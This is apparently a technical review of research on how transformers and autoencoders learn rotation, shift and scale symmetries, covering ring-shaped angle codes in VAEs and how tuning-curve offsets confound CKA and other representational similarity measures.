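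Low error alone is limited evidence, because attention spread evenly over all 1,024 points would give perfectly invariant weights that contain no information about the shape. Comparing how much the weights change under rotation with how much they differ between two unrelated objects could rule this out. The derivation also assumes that the rotation acts directly on the tokens, but the real tokens have already passed through a projection with a constant term and through LayerNorm. Even when the weights are stable, the value vectors they average still depend on the orientation. Later steps have to remove that dependence for the output to be invariant, and Santos-Escriche and colleagues do not trace how.

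### Shifts and changes of size

A network can become invariant to shifts by measuring each point relative to a reference. If it subtracts from each point a weighted average of all the points, a shift by t gives

(xᵢ + t) − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(xⱼ + t) = xᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ,

because the weights add up to 1. The reference could be the centre of the object, with equal weights, or a single landmark point that has all the weight. In either case the weights must not change when the object moves. One simple rule that meets this condition is to choose the point farthest in a fixed direction, since a shift adds the same amount to every point's score.

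Santos-Escriche and colleagues examined the first block's attention weights for three test objects and their shifted copies. All the attention went to one point, often the same point in every copy, which is consistent with subtracting a landmark and rules out subtracting the centre. Across the whole test set, the attention output pointed in a direction opposed to the token it was added to, as a subtraction requires. They also trained reduced networks on 3D Topology that contained only LayerNorm and attention, with and without residual connections. Only the networks with residual connections both learned to classify the shapes and became invariant to shifts. The residual connection carries xᵢ forward, so without it there is nothing to subtract the landmark from.

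LayerNorm accounts for most of the transformer's invariance to changes in size. It subtracts a token's average and divides by its standard deviation, so the tokens (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1). Some error remains because the constant term in the input projection does not grow with the object, and because the residual connection carries the token past LayerNorm at its original size. Reduced networks without residual connections easily became invariant to size while solving 3D Topology. In the second block of the full transformer, the attention output was much larger than the token it was added to, which made the token's dependence on size almost negligible. This did not happen in the first block.

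These reduced networks show that a few components are enough to learn each invariance, but not that the full transformer relies on the same components. The evidence from the full transformer consists of measured activations, and Santos-Escriche and colleagues leave interventions to future work. One intervention would be to force a trained network's attention onto a different landmark for the shifted copy only. If the network uses the landmark as its reference, its prediction should change.

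The mechanisms also suggest why combinations of symmetries are harder to learn. A network exactly invariant to shifts and to rotations would also be invariant to both together, since f(t(Rx)) = f(Rx) = f(x), so the difficulty must arise in training. Invariance to shifts depends on the residual connection, while invariance to size requires the network to suppress it. Santos-Escriche and colleagues mention such conflicts as a possible cause, along with sparser coverage of the larger groups and the build-up of small errors. Networks with two and four attention heads did only slightly better on combinations, which suggests that competition within a single head is not the main problem. The heads also did not specialize in different symmetries. In a two-head network trained on rotations and shifts, one head was more invariant than the other to both.

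Invariant attention can also support an equivariant output. In another experiment, the transformer predicted the direction perpendicular to an object's surface at every point. This direction has to turn with the object. If the attention weights stay fixed and the value vectors turn, their weighted average turns too. The trained network's attention weights were nearly invariant, and so were the dot products between its value vectors, as expected if the vectors followed a length-preserving rule. The perceptron after the attention step weakened this regularity but did not eliminate it.

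### Extrapolating to larger transformations

To test whether invariance extends beyond the training range, Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained on small transformations and tested on larger ones.

| Transformation | Training range | Held-out range |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, with or without reflection | 0 to 90 degrees | 90 to 180 degrees |
| Shift | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Scaling | 1 to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2 times |

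The transformer was compared with two other networks of about the same size, DeepSets and PointNet. DeepSets processes every point separately and adds up the results. PointNet takes the maximum instead of the sum. It also has small subnetworks that predict a matrix and apply it to all the points, so it can learn to turn an object to a standard orientation.

On ModelNet10, all three networks handled scaling well in both ranges. DeepSets did much worse than the others on the remaining groups, and its accuracy on large shifts was close to chance. PointNet was the most accurate on rotations, but the transformer came close without any component designed for alignment. On shifts, the transformer had a clearly lower invariance error than PointNet and slightly higher accuracy in the held-out range. PointNet may be weaker on shifts because its alignment matrix can rotate an object back but can't move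 it back to the origin.

The transformer's success on larger rotations is evidence that it uses dot products, which work at every angle. A matrix B that preserved score differences only for the training copies would not be expected to work at 150 degrees. The transformer was least reliable on large shifts. It also did worse on them when the same transformer predicted a property of small molecules, and on 3D Tetris the result depended on the training settings.

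The training and held-out ranges for rotation may not be as separate as they look. The sampling formula draws one coefficient for each of the three rotation generators. If the limits apply to each coefficient, three coefficients of 60 degrees give a training rotation of 104 degrees. Three of 170 degrees give a held-out rotation of 294 degrees, which is the same as turning the object 66 degrees the opposite way about the same axis, a smaller rotation than the training one.

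In Perin and Deny's experiment, only one class lacked a pose, so the training labels favoured the rule that an upright image is never a 5. Here, every class lacks the same range of rotations, and no training example counts against the correct answer. Each class also appears in many orientations, so the transformer never has to apply what it learned from chairs to a table it has seen in fewer poses. Its success therefore doesn't show that it could pass Perin and Deny's test. Holding out the large rotations of chairs alone would be a closer comparison.

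The choice of held-out rotations also matters. In *Vector Neurons* (2021), a PointNet trained on ModelNet40 objects rotated about the vertical axis classified 85.9% correctly under such rotations, but only 19.6% under arbitrary ones. Training on arbitrary rotations raised accuracy on them to 74.7%. Rotations about the vertical axis come from a single generator, so repeating them never tips an object over. The transformer was trained on small rotations about all axes, which involve all three generators and can be combined to produce any rotation. Its training data therefore contained the information needed to infer the whole group, unlike the vertical rotations.

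Networks trained with broad rotation augmentation can still be less accurate than one with built-in invariance. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* retrained five standard point-cloud networks with rotations of up to 270 degrees about each axis and tested them every 10 degrees. RIConv++, a rotation-invariant network, was between 90.7% and 94.7% accurate at every angle. The standard networks were still less accurate, and not only at large rotations. In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and colleagues found that augmentation quickly reduced the share of molecular models' loss due to imperfect symmetry to 2% or less.

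### From coordinates to images and text

The rotation mechanism depends on the form of the input. Each token starts as a point's coordinates, and a rotation multiplies every point by the same matrix. The coordinates already give each point's position, so the transformer can work without positional encoding.

In an image transformer, by contrast, rotating the input generally changes the attention scores. Perin and Deny's transformer divided each 28-by-28-pixel digit into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. A quarter turn moves whole patches and reorders the pixels within each one in the same way, so the dot products between patches stay the same. But without positional encoding, a transformer would give the same output if someone shuffled the patches, and would lose most of the digit's shape. Positional encoding solves this by adding a vector for each location, but the scores then also depend on where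 the patches are, and a quarter turn generally changes them. At other angles, strokes cross from one patch to another, and even the dot products between patches change.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested four kinds of positional encoding on 3D Tetris. The first added waves computed from each point's coordinates to its token, and the second reduced the attention scores of distant pairs. The third learned an adjustment for each rounded displacement between points, and the fourth rotated queries and keys, the vectors whose dot product gives an attention score, by angles that depended on the coordinates. Accuracy stayed about the same as without positional encoding, and the attention weights remained nearly invariant. However, all four encodings were computed from coordinates the network already had, and each shape had only four points. The experiment shows that extra geometric information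 does not prevent the transformer from learning these invariances, but doesn't test an encoding that assigns a fixed vector to each location in an image.

Language is even less like a point cloud, because words have no spatial coordinates to rotate and their order carries meaning. A transformer trained on text might learn internal vectors for words or numbers that rotate together when the text changes in a certain way. It would have to learn that structure during training, whereas the point-cloud transformer receives it with the input.

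## Autoencoders that store a digit's angle as a ring

Unlike the point-cloud transformer, an autoencoder trained on images of rotated digits receives only pixels and has to represent every orientation with a short list of numbers, called the code. Its encoder maps an image to a code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt images. It uses no labels or angles, so any order among the codes comes from the images and how the network compresses them.

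The decoder can rebuild a 4 at the right angle only if the code contains the angle. The encoder is continuous, so a small turn of the image moves the code only slightly, and a full turn brings it back to its starting point. The codes for all rotations of one digit therefore form a closed curve. This curve can still cross itself, bunch up at some angles, or shrink to a point if the code doesn't depend on the angle.

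### Why one number cannot hold an angle

Suppose the code is a single number c(θ) that varies continuously with the angle. The difference between the codes of two opposite poses is

d(θ) = c(θ) − c(θ + 180°).

Rotating the digit by half a turn swaps the two opposite poses, so the difference between their codes changes sign: d(θ + 180°) = −d(θ). If the code is continuous, this difference must be zero at some angle, where two opposite poses have the same code. To distinguish every pose, the code must jump somewhere, as an ordinary angle does between 359 degrees and 0. This jump is called a cut.

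A real network can't make its output jump, so it replaces the cut with a steep stretch in which the angle comes out badly wrong. In *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, Sergei Kalinin estimates that with an idealised encoder that can resolve K frequencies of the angle, about 0.27/K of the poses decode to an angle more than a quarter turn off. With K = 5, that is about 5% of the poses, or 19 degrees of the circle. Only a more flexible encoder can narrow this stretch. Using two numbers, a cosine and a sine, removes the problem because they trace a circle without a gap. This is consistent with the smaller errors of Woehrer's angle estimators that output a cosine and a sine.

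### Separate codes for shape and angle

Some autoencoders are meant to store a digit's shape in one part of the code and its angle in another, so that turning the image by α always advances the angle part by α. A continuous encoder cannot do this for digits that look the same after a partial turn. A half turn of a perfect 0 gives the same image and therefore the same code, but the angle part should have advanced by 180 degrees. A half turn of a slightly lopsided 0 hardly changes its pixels but must still move the angle part to the opposite side of its circle, so the encoder's output changes more and more steeply as the 0 approaches perfect symmetry.

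Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny showed in 2021 that separate codes lead to such discontinuities for a broad family of image transformations, and called them topological defects. Kalinin reaches a similar conclusion for any image that looks the same two or more times during a full turn. Even if the angle output lies on a circle, it must have at least one cut, unless it represents the angle only up to the symmetry.

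The remedy that Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny proposed is to let a rotation act on the whole code through what they call distributed operators. A small example is the code

(a cos θ, a sin θ, b cos 2θ, b sin 2θ),

where a and b depend on the shape of the digit. Turning the image by α rotates the first pair by α and the second by 2α, and the same matrix does this for every digit. For a perfect 0, a is zero. For a nearly symmetrical 0, a is small, so a half turn moves the code by only 2a and nothing has to jump. The drawback is that shape and angle now share the same four numbers.

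### Rings that go around twice

Kalinin tested how a variational autoencoder (VAE) with a two-number code arranges rotated digits. For each image, the encoder of a VAE outputs a mean and a spread that describe a small cloud of possible codes, and the decoder receives a random point from that cloud. A penalty with weight β pulls the clouds towards a standard bell-shaped distribution around the origin. Because neighbouring clouds overlap, nearby codes have to decode to similar images.

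For a rotating image, the theory in the preprint predicts a ring whose size follows from a short calculation. At the optimum, each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 over all images, including the spread s² of the clouds themselves. Points on a ring of radius ρ have variance ρ²/2 in each coordinate, so

ρ²/2 + s² = 1,

and the radius approaches √2 as the clouds shrink. The centre of the ring is equally close to every angle. There the decoder outputs the average of the digit over all rotations, which is a blur.

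The winding number is the number of times a closed curve goes around a point. To find it, one rotates an image through a full turn in small steps, adds up the changes in the code's direction as seen from the centre of the ring, and divides the total by 360 degrees. For the digits 0, 1 and 8, Kalinin found that the code went around the ring twice in 97 to 100% of these full turns.

The doubling occurs because a perfect 8 looks the same after a half turn, so its code completes a loop of the ring by 180 degrees and repeats it during the second half of the turn. The codes for poses 90 degrees apart therefore lie on opposite sides of the ring. In theory, they are at most 2√2 ≈ 2.83 apart, and the measured average distances were 2.7 to 2.8. Poses 180 degrees apart should have the same code, and the average distances between their codes were 0.17 to 0.67.

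Handwritten digits are only roughly symmetrical, and the networks encoded some of the asymmetry. Kalinin compared each rebuilt image with the original and with the original turned upside down. For the 0, the errors were 6.3 and 6.8, so the decoder hardly distinguished the two poses. For the 1, they were 12.7 and 37.3, so the small distance between the codes of an upright and an inverted 1 was enough for the decoder to distinguish them. All these sweeps started from training images, so they do not test whether the codes of digits in new handwriting also form a ring.

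### Digits without the symmetry

A fourth VAE, trained on 0, 1, 3 and 8 together, complicates the explanation, because the code for the 3 also went around twice, although a 3 has no half-turn symmetry. The decoded images of the 3 still distinguished the two halves of the turn. An exact half-turn symmetry forces the winding number to be even, but Kalinin's result shows that it can be even without that symmetry.

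The theory suggests a possible reason. Suppose a strong part of the image's variation, of strength A₂, repeats every half turn, and a weak part, of strength A₁, repeats only after a full turn. A ring that goes around once has room for both, but each half turn gets only half of the ring. To store the strong part equally well, the clouds must be half as wide, which raises the penalty by ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A ring that goes around twice avoids this cost and loses the weak part. For ideal rings, going around once is better only if

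A₁ > ln(4 + A₁/A₂),

which is about 1.4 when A₂ is much larger than A₁.

Both strengths are image variances divided by a quantity proportional to β, so a larger β makes them smaller. By this formula, the same digits could wind around the centre once in one network and twice in another trained with a larger β. Training could also leave a network with the worse of the two arrangements, because a curve in the plane can only change its winding number by passing through the blurred centre. This may be what happened to the 3, but sharing its two coordinates with three other digits could also have affected the result.

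The network fitted the rings into the limited space by nesting them. The ring for the 0 had a radius of 0.40 and the ring for the 1 had a radius of 2.24, with the 3 and the 8 in between. Direction from the centre gave the pose, up to a half turn, and distance gave information about the class. This order is plausible because turning a round 0 changes fewer pixels than turning a 1.

A code can also be too small to keep every factor. In theory, a VAE could fold an extra factor into a coordinate already in use, like lines of text that run back and forth down a page. Kalinin trained VAEs with two-number codes on synthetic data with three independent factors. The VAEs usually suppressed the third factor or mixed it with the other two instead of folding it neatly. So if a probe finds no angle in a very small code, the network may have had no room for it.

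Even for a single digit, two coordinates can be too few. A curve in the plane that goes around twice must cross itself, so two different poses have the same mean code at the crossing. With a third coordinate, the two loops could pass without touching. Kalinin notes that no one has yet tested this on a trained network.

### What a linear probe finds on a doubled ring

Suppose the code is exactly

(cos 2θ, sin 2θ),

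and the digits are spread evenly over a full turn. A linear probe for cos θ looks for the best numbers p, q and r in p cos 2θ + q sin 2θ + r. The average of the product of cos θ and cos 2θ is

½ (average of cos θ + average of cos 3θ) = 0,

and the average of cos θ sin 2θ is also zero. The best choice is therefore p = q = r = 0, and the probe explains none of the variance. A more flexible probe would do no better here, because the code is the same at θ and θ + 180° while cos θ has opposite signs. A probe for cos 2θ, on the other hand, succeeds perfectly, since it only has to read the first coordinate.

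The range of angles also matters. The table shows the share of variance that a linear probe explains with this code.

| Angles in the data | cos θ | sin θ | cos 2θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full turn | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| −90° to 90° | 95% | 72% | 100% |

A tester who trained a probe only on digits turned by at most 90 degrees either way could conclude that the code contains the ordinary angle. That probe would fail on an upside-down digit, because an upside-down digit has the same code as an upright one.

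Real codes can lie between these cases, as the 1 did. Adding a small term to the doubled ring gives

(cos 2θ + ε cos θ, sin 2θ + ε sin θ).

Opposite poses are now 2ε apart, while poses a quarter turn apart are separated by about 2. The largest ratio in Kalinin's measurements, 0.67 to 2.7, corresponds to an ε of about 0.25. Over a full turn, a linear probe for cos θ explains ε²/(1 + ε²) of the variance, or about 6%. But this curve crosses itself only once, so without noise a flexible probe could recover the full angle almost everywhere. The low linear score would mean the angle is hard to read linearly, even though the code still contains it. Testing cos mθ and sin mθ for several values of m, with digits over the full circle, helps distinguish these possibilities.

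### Units that respond to an arc of angles

Even if the codes form a ring, a single unit may respond to scattered angles. *Learning Coherent Representations* (Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training penalty that discourages this. The penalty applies to nonnegative codes. It pushes each unit to respond to images with similar codes, and each image to activate units with similar response patterns. It also requires at least one unit to describe each image well, and each unit to be necessary for describing at least one image. If the images lie on a circle, the units should then divide it into continuous arcs.

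They tested the penalty on MNIST digits at 72 evenly spaced angles, with 250 images per angle, and kept a tenth of the data for the analysis. Their score for a unit is the mean resultant length (MRL),

MRL = |Σⱼ cⱼ exp(iθⱼ)| / Σⱼ cⱼ,

where cⱼ is the unit's activation for image j and θⱼ is that image's angle. Each image contributes an arrow that points in the direction of its angle and is as long as the activation. The score divides the length of the arrows' sum by their total length. It is 1 if the unit responds at a single angle and 0 if it responds equally at all of them. A score above 0.5 counts as tuned.

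A unit that responds equally at 40 and 220 degrees also scores 0, because its arrows cancel. Gaukstad and colleagues say that networks often encode opposite angles together, even for the digits 3, 6 and 7, which lack half-turn symmetry. So they added a second score that doubles every angle before summing, which makes opposite angles add up. The table gives averages over five training runs on the digit 6. The sparsity penalty in the second row is a common alternative that keeps activations small.

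| Training | MRL | Tuned units | Doubled-angle MRL | Tuned units, doubled angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.46 | 43.8% | 0.29 | 13.2% |
| Sparsity penalty | 0.58 | 63.3% | 0.43 | 37.7% |
| Coherence penalty | 0.88 | 100% | 0.63 | 100% |

The coherence penalty made every unit tuned, and all three networks rebuilt the images about equally well. This result shows what training can achieve with a suitable objective. Only the first row shows an autoencoder trained without an objective that encourages tuning, and fewer than half of its units were tuned.

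These averages are weak evidence that the networks encoded opposite 6s together, because a single narrow peak also raises the doubled-angle score. If a unit has one bell-shaped peak and an ordinary score of 0.88, its doubled-angle score should be about 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.60, close to the 0.63 in the last row. The same calculation for the first row gives 0.04, well below the actual 0.29. The excess could come from units with two opposite peaks or from a mixture of sharply and broadly tuned units. Comparing the scores unit by unit would help, because a unit with two equal and opposite peaks has a low ordinary score and a high doubled-angle score.

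The experiment with two digits, 3 and 7, gives clearer evidence of doubling. Training with the coherence penalty produced two kinds of solution. In one, the digits stayed apart and the angles looped around twice. In the other, both digits merged into a single ring without a double loop, and the code lost the information about which digit it was. The images of 3 and 7 therefore don't require a doubled ring. Networks trained in the same way can arrive at different geometries, and a handful of runs is too few to show how much they vary. Adding a strong sparsity penalty reliably produced codes that separated the two digits.

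Gaukstad and colleagues detected rings with persistent homology, which connects all codes within some distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and records how long each loop lasts. The method works on the full code and doesn't require a picture. But it would find one long-lived loop whether the digit's code goes around that loop once or twice, so the tester also has to compare positions on the ring with the true angles. Gaukstad and colleagues did this for the 6 and confirmed that the ring followed the angle.

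### Opposite quarter turns in a classifier

The resemblance between opposite poses also appears outside autoencoders. *Structure is in the zoom* (Amin, 2026), a workshop paper mainly about recordings from visual cortex, includes a control experiment with two digit classifiers. The experiment rotated each MNIST image by a random multiple of 90°, so blur from interpolation can't explain the result. One classifier was an ordinary convolutional network. The other applied the same layers to all four rotations of an image and averaged the results, which made its final features exactly invariant to these rotations.

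Let m₀, m₉₀, m₁₈₀ and m₂₇₀ be a layer's average activations for the four poses. Their variation has two parts. One consists of the differences between opposite poses, m₀ − m₁₈₀ and m₉₀ − m₂₇₀. The other is the difference between the upright and inverted poses on one side and the two sideways poses on the other,

m₀ + m₁₈₀ − m₉₀ − m₂₇₀.

In the layers that contained rotation information, the second part accounted for 97 to 99% of the variance between the four averages. It also dominated in the raw pixels, so Amin attributes this to the images, in which handwritten strokes have a clear orientation but only a weak direction. This kind of pixel similarity could also explain why a 3 goes around a ring twice.

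The variation in activations around each average followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns of variation, opposite rotations scored 0.99 to 1.00 and neighbouring ones 0.62 to 0.997. Rotation accounted for only 0.0005 of the variance in the invariant features, which served as a check. In the ordinary network, it accounted for 0.006 of the variance in the first layer, rising to 0.088 in the third.

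However, these averages cover all the digits. A layer could separate upright 4s from inverted 4s along one direction and upright 7s from inverted 7s along another, and the differences would partly cancel in the averages. The experiment therefore shows that the layers have little signal for "upside down" that is common across digits, but they may still have separate signals for individual digits.

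### From a picture of a ring to its use

In an autoencoder with a two-number code, the decoder receives only those two numbers, so if the rebuilt digits have the right orientation, it must be using the code's position on the ring. Another simple test is to intervene by choosing codes directly and looking at the decoded images. Kalinin did this with a VAE trained on images of playing-card suits, and moving the code along a suit's curve changed the orientation of the decoded suit. On a doubled ring, moving the code a quarter of the way around should turn the image by about 45 degrees, compared with 90 on an ordinary ring.

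With longer codes, a picture can hide the part that matters. Suppose the code is

(cos θ, sin θ, 3 cos 2θ, 3 sin 2θ).

The last two numbers account for 90% of the variance, so a projection onto the two directions with the most variance shows only a doubled ring, on which upright and inverted digits appear to coincide even though the first two numbers give the exact angle. The projection also doesn't show which pair the decoder uses. Testing that requires changing each pair separately and measuring how far the output image turns. UMAP, which Gaukstad and colleagues used for their pictures, is designed to keep neighbouring points together but doesn't preserve distances, so a round ring in a UMAP picture is little evidence that the underlying ring is round.

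In a classifier, a ring may just be carried over from the pixels. The differences between rotations in Amin's ordinary network grew with depth, but this doesn't show that the network's predicted digits depend on them. A direct test would be to remove the differences between the four average activations and check whether the predictions change.

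## A thousand networks trained on one rotated character

Two autoencoders can both store an image's angle as a ring and rebuild every image equally well, yet differ in which angles their units respond to most strongly. One network's units might respond most strongly at 0, 24 and 48 degrees, and so on around the circle, and the other's at 12, 36 and 60. If the training images cover all angles evenly, neither arrangement is better. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that this arbitrary offset can still change a network's RSM, and therefore CKA and other scores computed from it.

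### Four neurons on a circle

Their simplest example replaces the images with directions in the plane, each specified by an angle θ. Four neurons respond to these inputs. Neuron i has a preferred direction θᵢ and responds to the half of the circle around it:

hᵢ(θ) = max(0, cos(θ − θᵢ)).

The preferred directions are φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°, where φ is an arbitrary offset. The table gives the four activations at two offsets.

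| Input direction | Activations at φ = 0° | Activations at φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| 180° | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| 270° | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

In the RSM, every input in the table has a similarity (dot product) of 1 with itself and 0 with the opposite input, whatever the offset. For inputs 90 degrees apart, the similarity is

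sin φ cos φ

for offsets between 0 and 90 degrees. It rises from 0 at φ = 0° to one half at 45°, then falls back to 0 at 90°, where each neuron has taken its neighbour's place.

Multiplying each neuron's preferred direction, as a unit vector, by its activation and adding up the results recovers the input exactly at every offset. This works because the neurons form two opposite pairs. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, each pair recovers the input's component along one axis, and the two axes are perpendicular. Three evenly spaced neurons would not be enough, because some inputs would activate only one of them, and that neuron's activation would be the same for inputs 10 degrees to the left and 10 degrees to the right of its preferred direction.

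CKA between the codes at 0 and 45 degrees is √(2/3), or about 0.82, on the four inputs in the table. It rises to about 0.94 with inputs spread evenly around the whole circle, so the size of the drop depends on the test inputs. With some test inputs there is no drop, because two inputs that activate the same pair of neurons have a similarity equal to the cosine of the angle between them, whatever the offset. For example, if all the test inputs lie between 10 and 50 degrees, offsets of 0 and 5 degrees give identical RSMs.

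### A ring without a matrix rule

The activations depend only on θ − φ, so increasing the offset by 45 degrees has the same effect as turning every input back by 45 degrees. So comparing two of these networks with CKA is the same calculation as testing one of them for equivariance with CKA.

A score of 0.82 or 0.94 rules out any length-preserving rule for this turn. No matrix can produce it, even one that changes lengths. At offset 0, the activations for an input at 45 degrees are (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), which is 0.71 times the sum of the activations for 0 and 90 degrees. A matrix that converted the activations at offset 0 into those at offset 45 would preserve that relation and give (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5) for the 45-degree input, but the actual activations are (1, 0, 0, 0).

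The angle can be read from this layer, which has a ring in the right order that the decoder uses, but no matrix describes how the layer changes under a 45-degree turn. A CKA below 1 is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that the angle is lost or unused. SVCCA would not solve the problem, because it is unaffected only by invertible linear maps, and no such map connects the two codes.

At a quarter turn, the four neurons swap places, which preserves all dot products, so CKA is exactly 1. In general, n identical, evenly spaced neurons pass the test at multiples of 360/n degrees. A ring of 15 would pass at 24 degrees but not at 90. Schlesinger and colleagues tested their image networks at quarter turns, where a layer with a code like the four-neuron one could get a perfect score without being equivariant to the angles in between.

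### Why performance does not depend on the offset

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the offset is irrelevant to any task that respects the symmetry. Let h be the encoder, f the readout, t(x) the correct answer for input x, and ℓ the loss. Changing the offset by a rotation g replaces h(x) with h(g⁻¹x), and the readout compensates by turning its output by g. The loss on x is then

ℓ(t(x), g f(h(g⁻¹x))).

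Now write x = gx′. If the correct answer turns with the input, this becomes

ℓ(g t(x′), g f(h(x′))).

If turning both the answer and the output by g leaves the loss unchanged, this equals the original network's loss on x′. Both networks then have the same average loss over all inputs, provided that turned inputs are as common as the originals. An autoencoder that learns to rebuild all rotations of an image meets these conditions, apart from small interpolation errors.

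For a task whose answer doesn't change with rotation, such as naming a character shown at every angle, even the readout can stay the same. Random noise in the activations makes no difference either, as long as it depends only on the activations. But if a task treats upright and sideways images differently from the rest, some offsets may be better than others.

The RSM is unchanged only under a stricter condition. For each rotation g, there must be an orthogonal matrix O(g), one that preserves lengths and angles, such that

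h(g⁻¹x) = O(g) h(x)

for every input x. The condition is necessary because two sets of vectors with the same dot products can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Networks with this kind of equivariance built in satisfy it, but ordinary networks need not.

### Many broad neurons, or a few that remain

The effect shrinks quickly as more neurons cover the circle. If n is a multiple of four and each neuron still responds to half the circle, the similarity of two inputs 90 degrees apart, divided by an input's similarity to itself, varies with the offset over a range of

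Δ = (2/n) tan(π/n).

| Neurons | Range Δ |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.025 |
| 32 | 0.006 |

With many neurons, the sum over them approaches an average over all preferred directions, so similarity depends only on the angle between the two inputs. The neurons must also be broadly tuned, because the variation depends roughly on their number multiplied by the width of their tuning. Halving the width changes the variation about as much as halving the number. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth expect the number of neurons needed to suppress the effect to grow exponentially with the dimension of the symmetric set of inputs.

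Training can leave only a few distinct neurons, so a large hidden layer doesn't guarantee dense coverage. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained autoencoders with 15 hidden neurons on random points in the plane. When they updated the weights after each example, noise in the updates aligned the neurons along four perpendicular directions. These directions kept drifting around the circle as training continued, and the RSM changed with them. With batches of 100 examples, the neurons stayed spread out. Adding a penalty on total activity while keeping the larger batches silenced all but four neurons, again with a different offset in each run.

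A penalty on activity does not select an offset if the inputs cover the circle evenly, because total activity is then the same at every offset. With a finite set of inputs, total activity does depend on the offset. For the four inputs in the first table, average activity per input is cos φ + sin φ, so the penalty favours offset 0 over offset 45, where activity is 41% higher. With 180 evenly spaced inputs, the corresponding difference is only about 0.01%.

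### One character at 180 angles

The neurons in these examples receive the angle almost directly. To test the effect on images, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders on 180 evenly spaced rotations of one Kuzushiji (handwritten Japanese) character. They chose this character because it has less self-symmetry than a digit such as 0. Each autoencoder had 784 input values, 32 hidden ReLU units and a different random initialization. A penalty on activity and slight noise in the weights encouraged each unit to respond to a limited range of angles.

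After training, the active units covered the circle roughly evenly, although their responses were noisy and their number varied between runs. The main results come from the runs with 15 active units. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth estimated a network's offset by first taking the largest activation at each angle, which gives a curve with one peak per unit. They then measured the phase of the curve's dominant wave.

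| Quantities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Size of the offset and similarity of two images 25 degrees apart | 0.76 |
| Offset and reconstruction loss | 0.03 |
| Difference in offset between two networks and their CKA | −0.91 |

The offset thus predicted much of the variation in similarity but essentially none of the variation in how well the networks rebuilt the images. Because the networks were trained separately, they also differed in other ways, so Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth isolated the offset by shifting all the response curves of each trained network by the same angle and recalculating the RSM. The similarity rose and fell once for every 360/n degrees of shift, where n is the number of active units, as in the examples with few neurons.

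The correlation of −0.91 comes from RSMs normalized so that every image has similarity 1 to itself. Without normalization, it was −0.56. In a linear fit, the difference in offset would explain about 83% of the variation in CKA with normalization and 31% without it. Standard linear CKA doesn't normalize each image's activations, so the result without normalization better indicates how strongly the offset affects the usual score.

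Fifteen units would produce almost no variation if each responded to half the circle, so narrower responses must matter here. In the simple model, the researchers compared inputs half a tuning width apart. If they chose the 25-degree separation by the same rule, the units responded to arcs of about 50 degrees. Fifteen such arcs total 750 degrees, close to the 720 degrees covered by four half-circle neurons. Each image would then activate about two units, as in the four-neuron example.

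### Three pretrained image models

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also tested three general-purpose image models. Two were convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and the more recent ConvNeXt-Tiny. The third was a small version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The models had about 12 to 29 million parameters. The researchers gave each model 360 rotated versions of the same character and recorded the model's final features.

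The features of the rotated images traced out curves rather than collapsing to a point, so none of the models was invariant. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth then compared each model's RSM with a copy in which the sequence of images started at a different angle. CKA varied systematically with the starting angle. Apart from interpolation errors, CKA would have stayed at 1 if the features had followed a length-preserving rule.

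They describe this result as an existence proof. It shows that the RSMs of pretrained models can depend on the offset, but not how common or large the effect is, or whether it affects what the models do. The test used one character and compared each model only with itself. It also didn't show that the shifted versions would work equally well, which the theorem guarantees only for autoencoders trained on a complete orbit. Object recognition is probably not exactly symmetric under rotation. Since most photographs are upright, training may favour particular offsets, and two separately trained models could then share one.

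### Comparing a small network with a large one

Suppose a researcher finds a ring in a small autoencoder and uses CKA to check whether a large model represents the rotated digits the same way. If both codes are sparse, a low score may only mean that their offsets differ. If the large model's code is dense and the digits cover the full circle, the offset can't affect the score, because similarity in the dense code depends only on the angle between images. For example, CKA between the four-neuron code and a code with very many half-circle neurons is about 0.98 at every offset. The researcher therefore needs to know how many distinct units are active, not just how wide the layer is.

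With a complete orbit, the researcher can also correct for the offset by shifting the starting angle of the images for one network, recalculating CKA at each shift and keeping the highest score. This would match the two four-neuron codes exactly. The shuffled control needs the same treatment, because taking the highest of many scores also raises the score expected by chance. The correction requires known angles and can't fully align rings with different numbers of units. An existing method, which subtracts the part of the RSM that comes from similarity between the input images, doesn't correct for the offset. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that it subtracts the same amount at every offset, so the difference remains.

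Another option is to emphasize nearby images. As the input turns, the activations in the four-neuron code move at the same speed whatever the offset, so small steps look the same in both networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel emphasizes local structure. This should make it less sensitive to the offset. But Schlesinger and colleagues warn that if the kernel is too narrow, shuffled pairs also score 1.

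A large model may also contain the small network's ring exactly and still get a low CKA score because it represents many other things. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how CKA changes when irrelevant noise is added to one of two identical representations. When the noise is strong, CKA falls to at most about √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the clean representation and P is the number of inputs. For a two-dimensional ring and 180 images, that is about 0.11.

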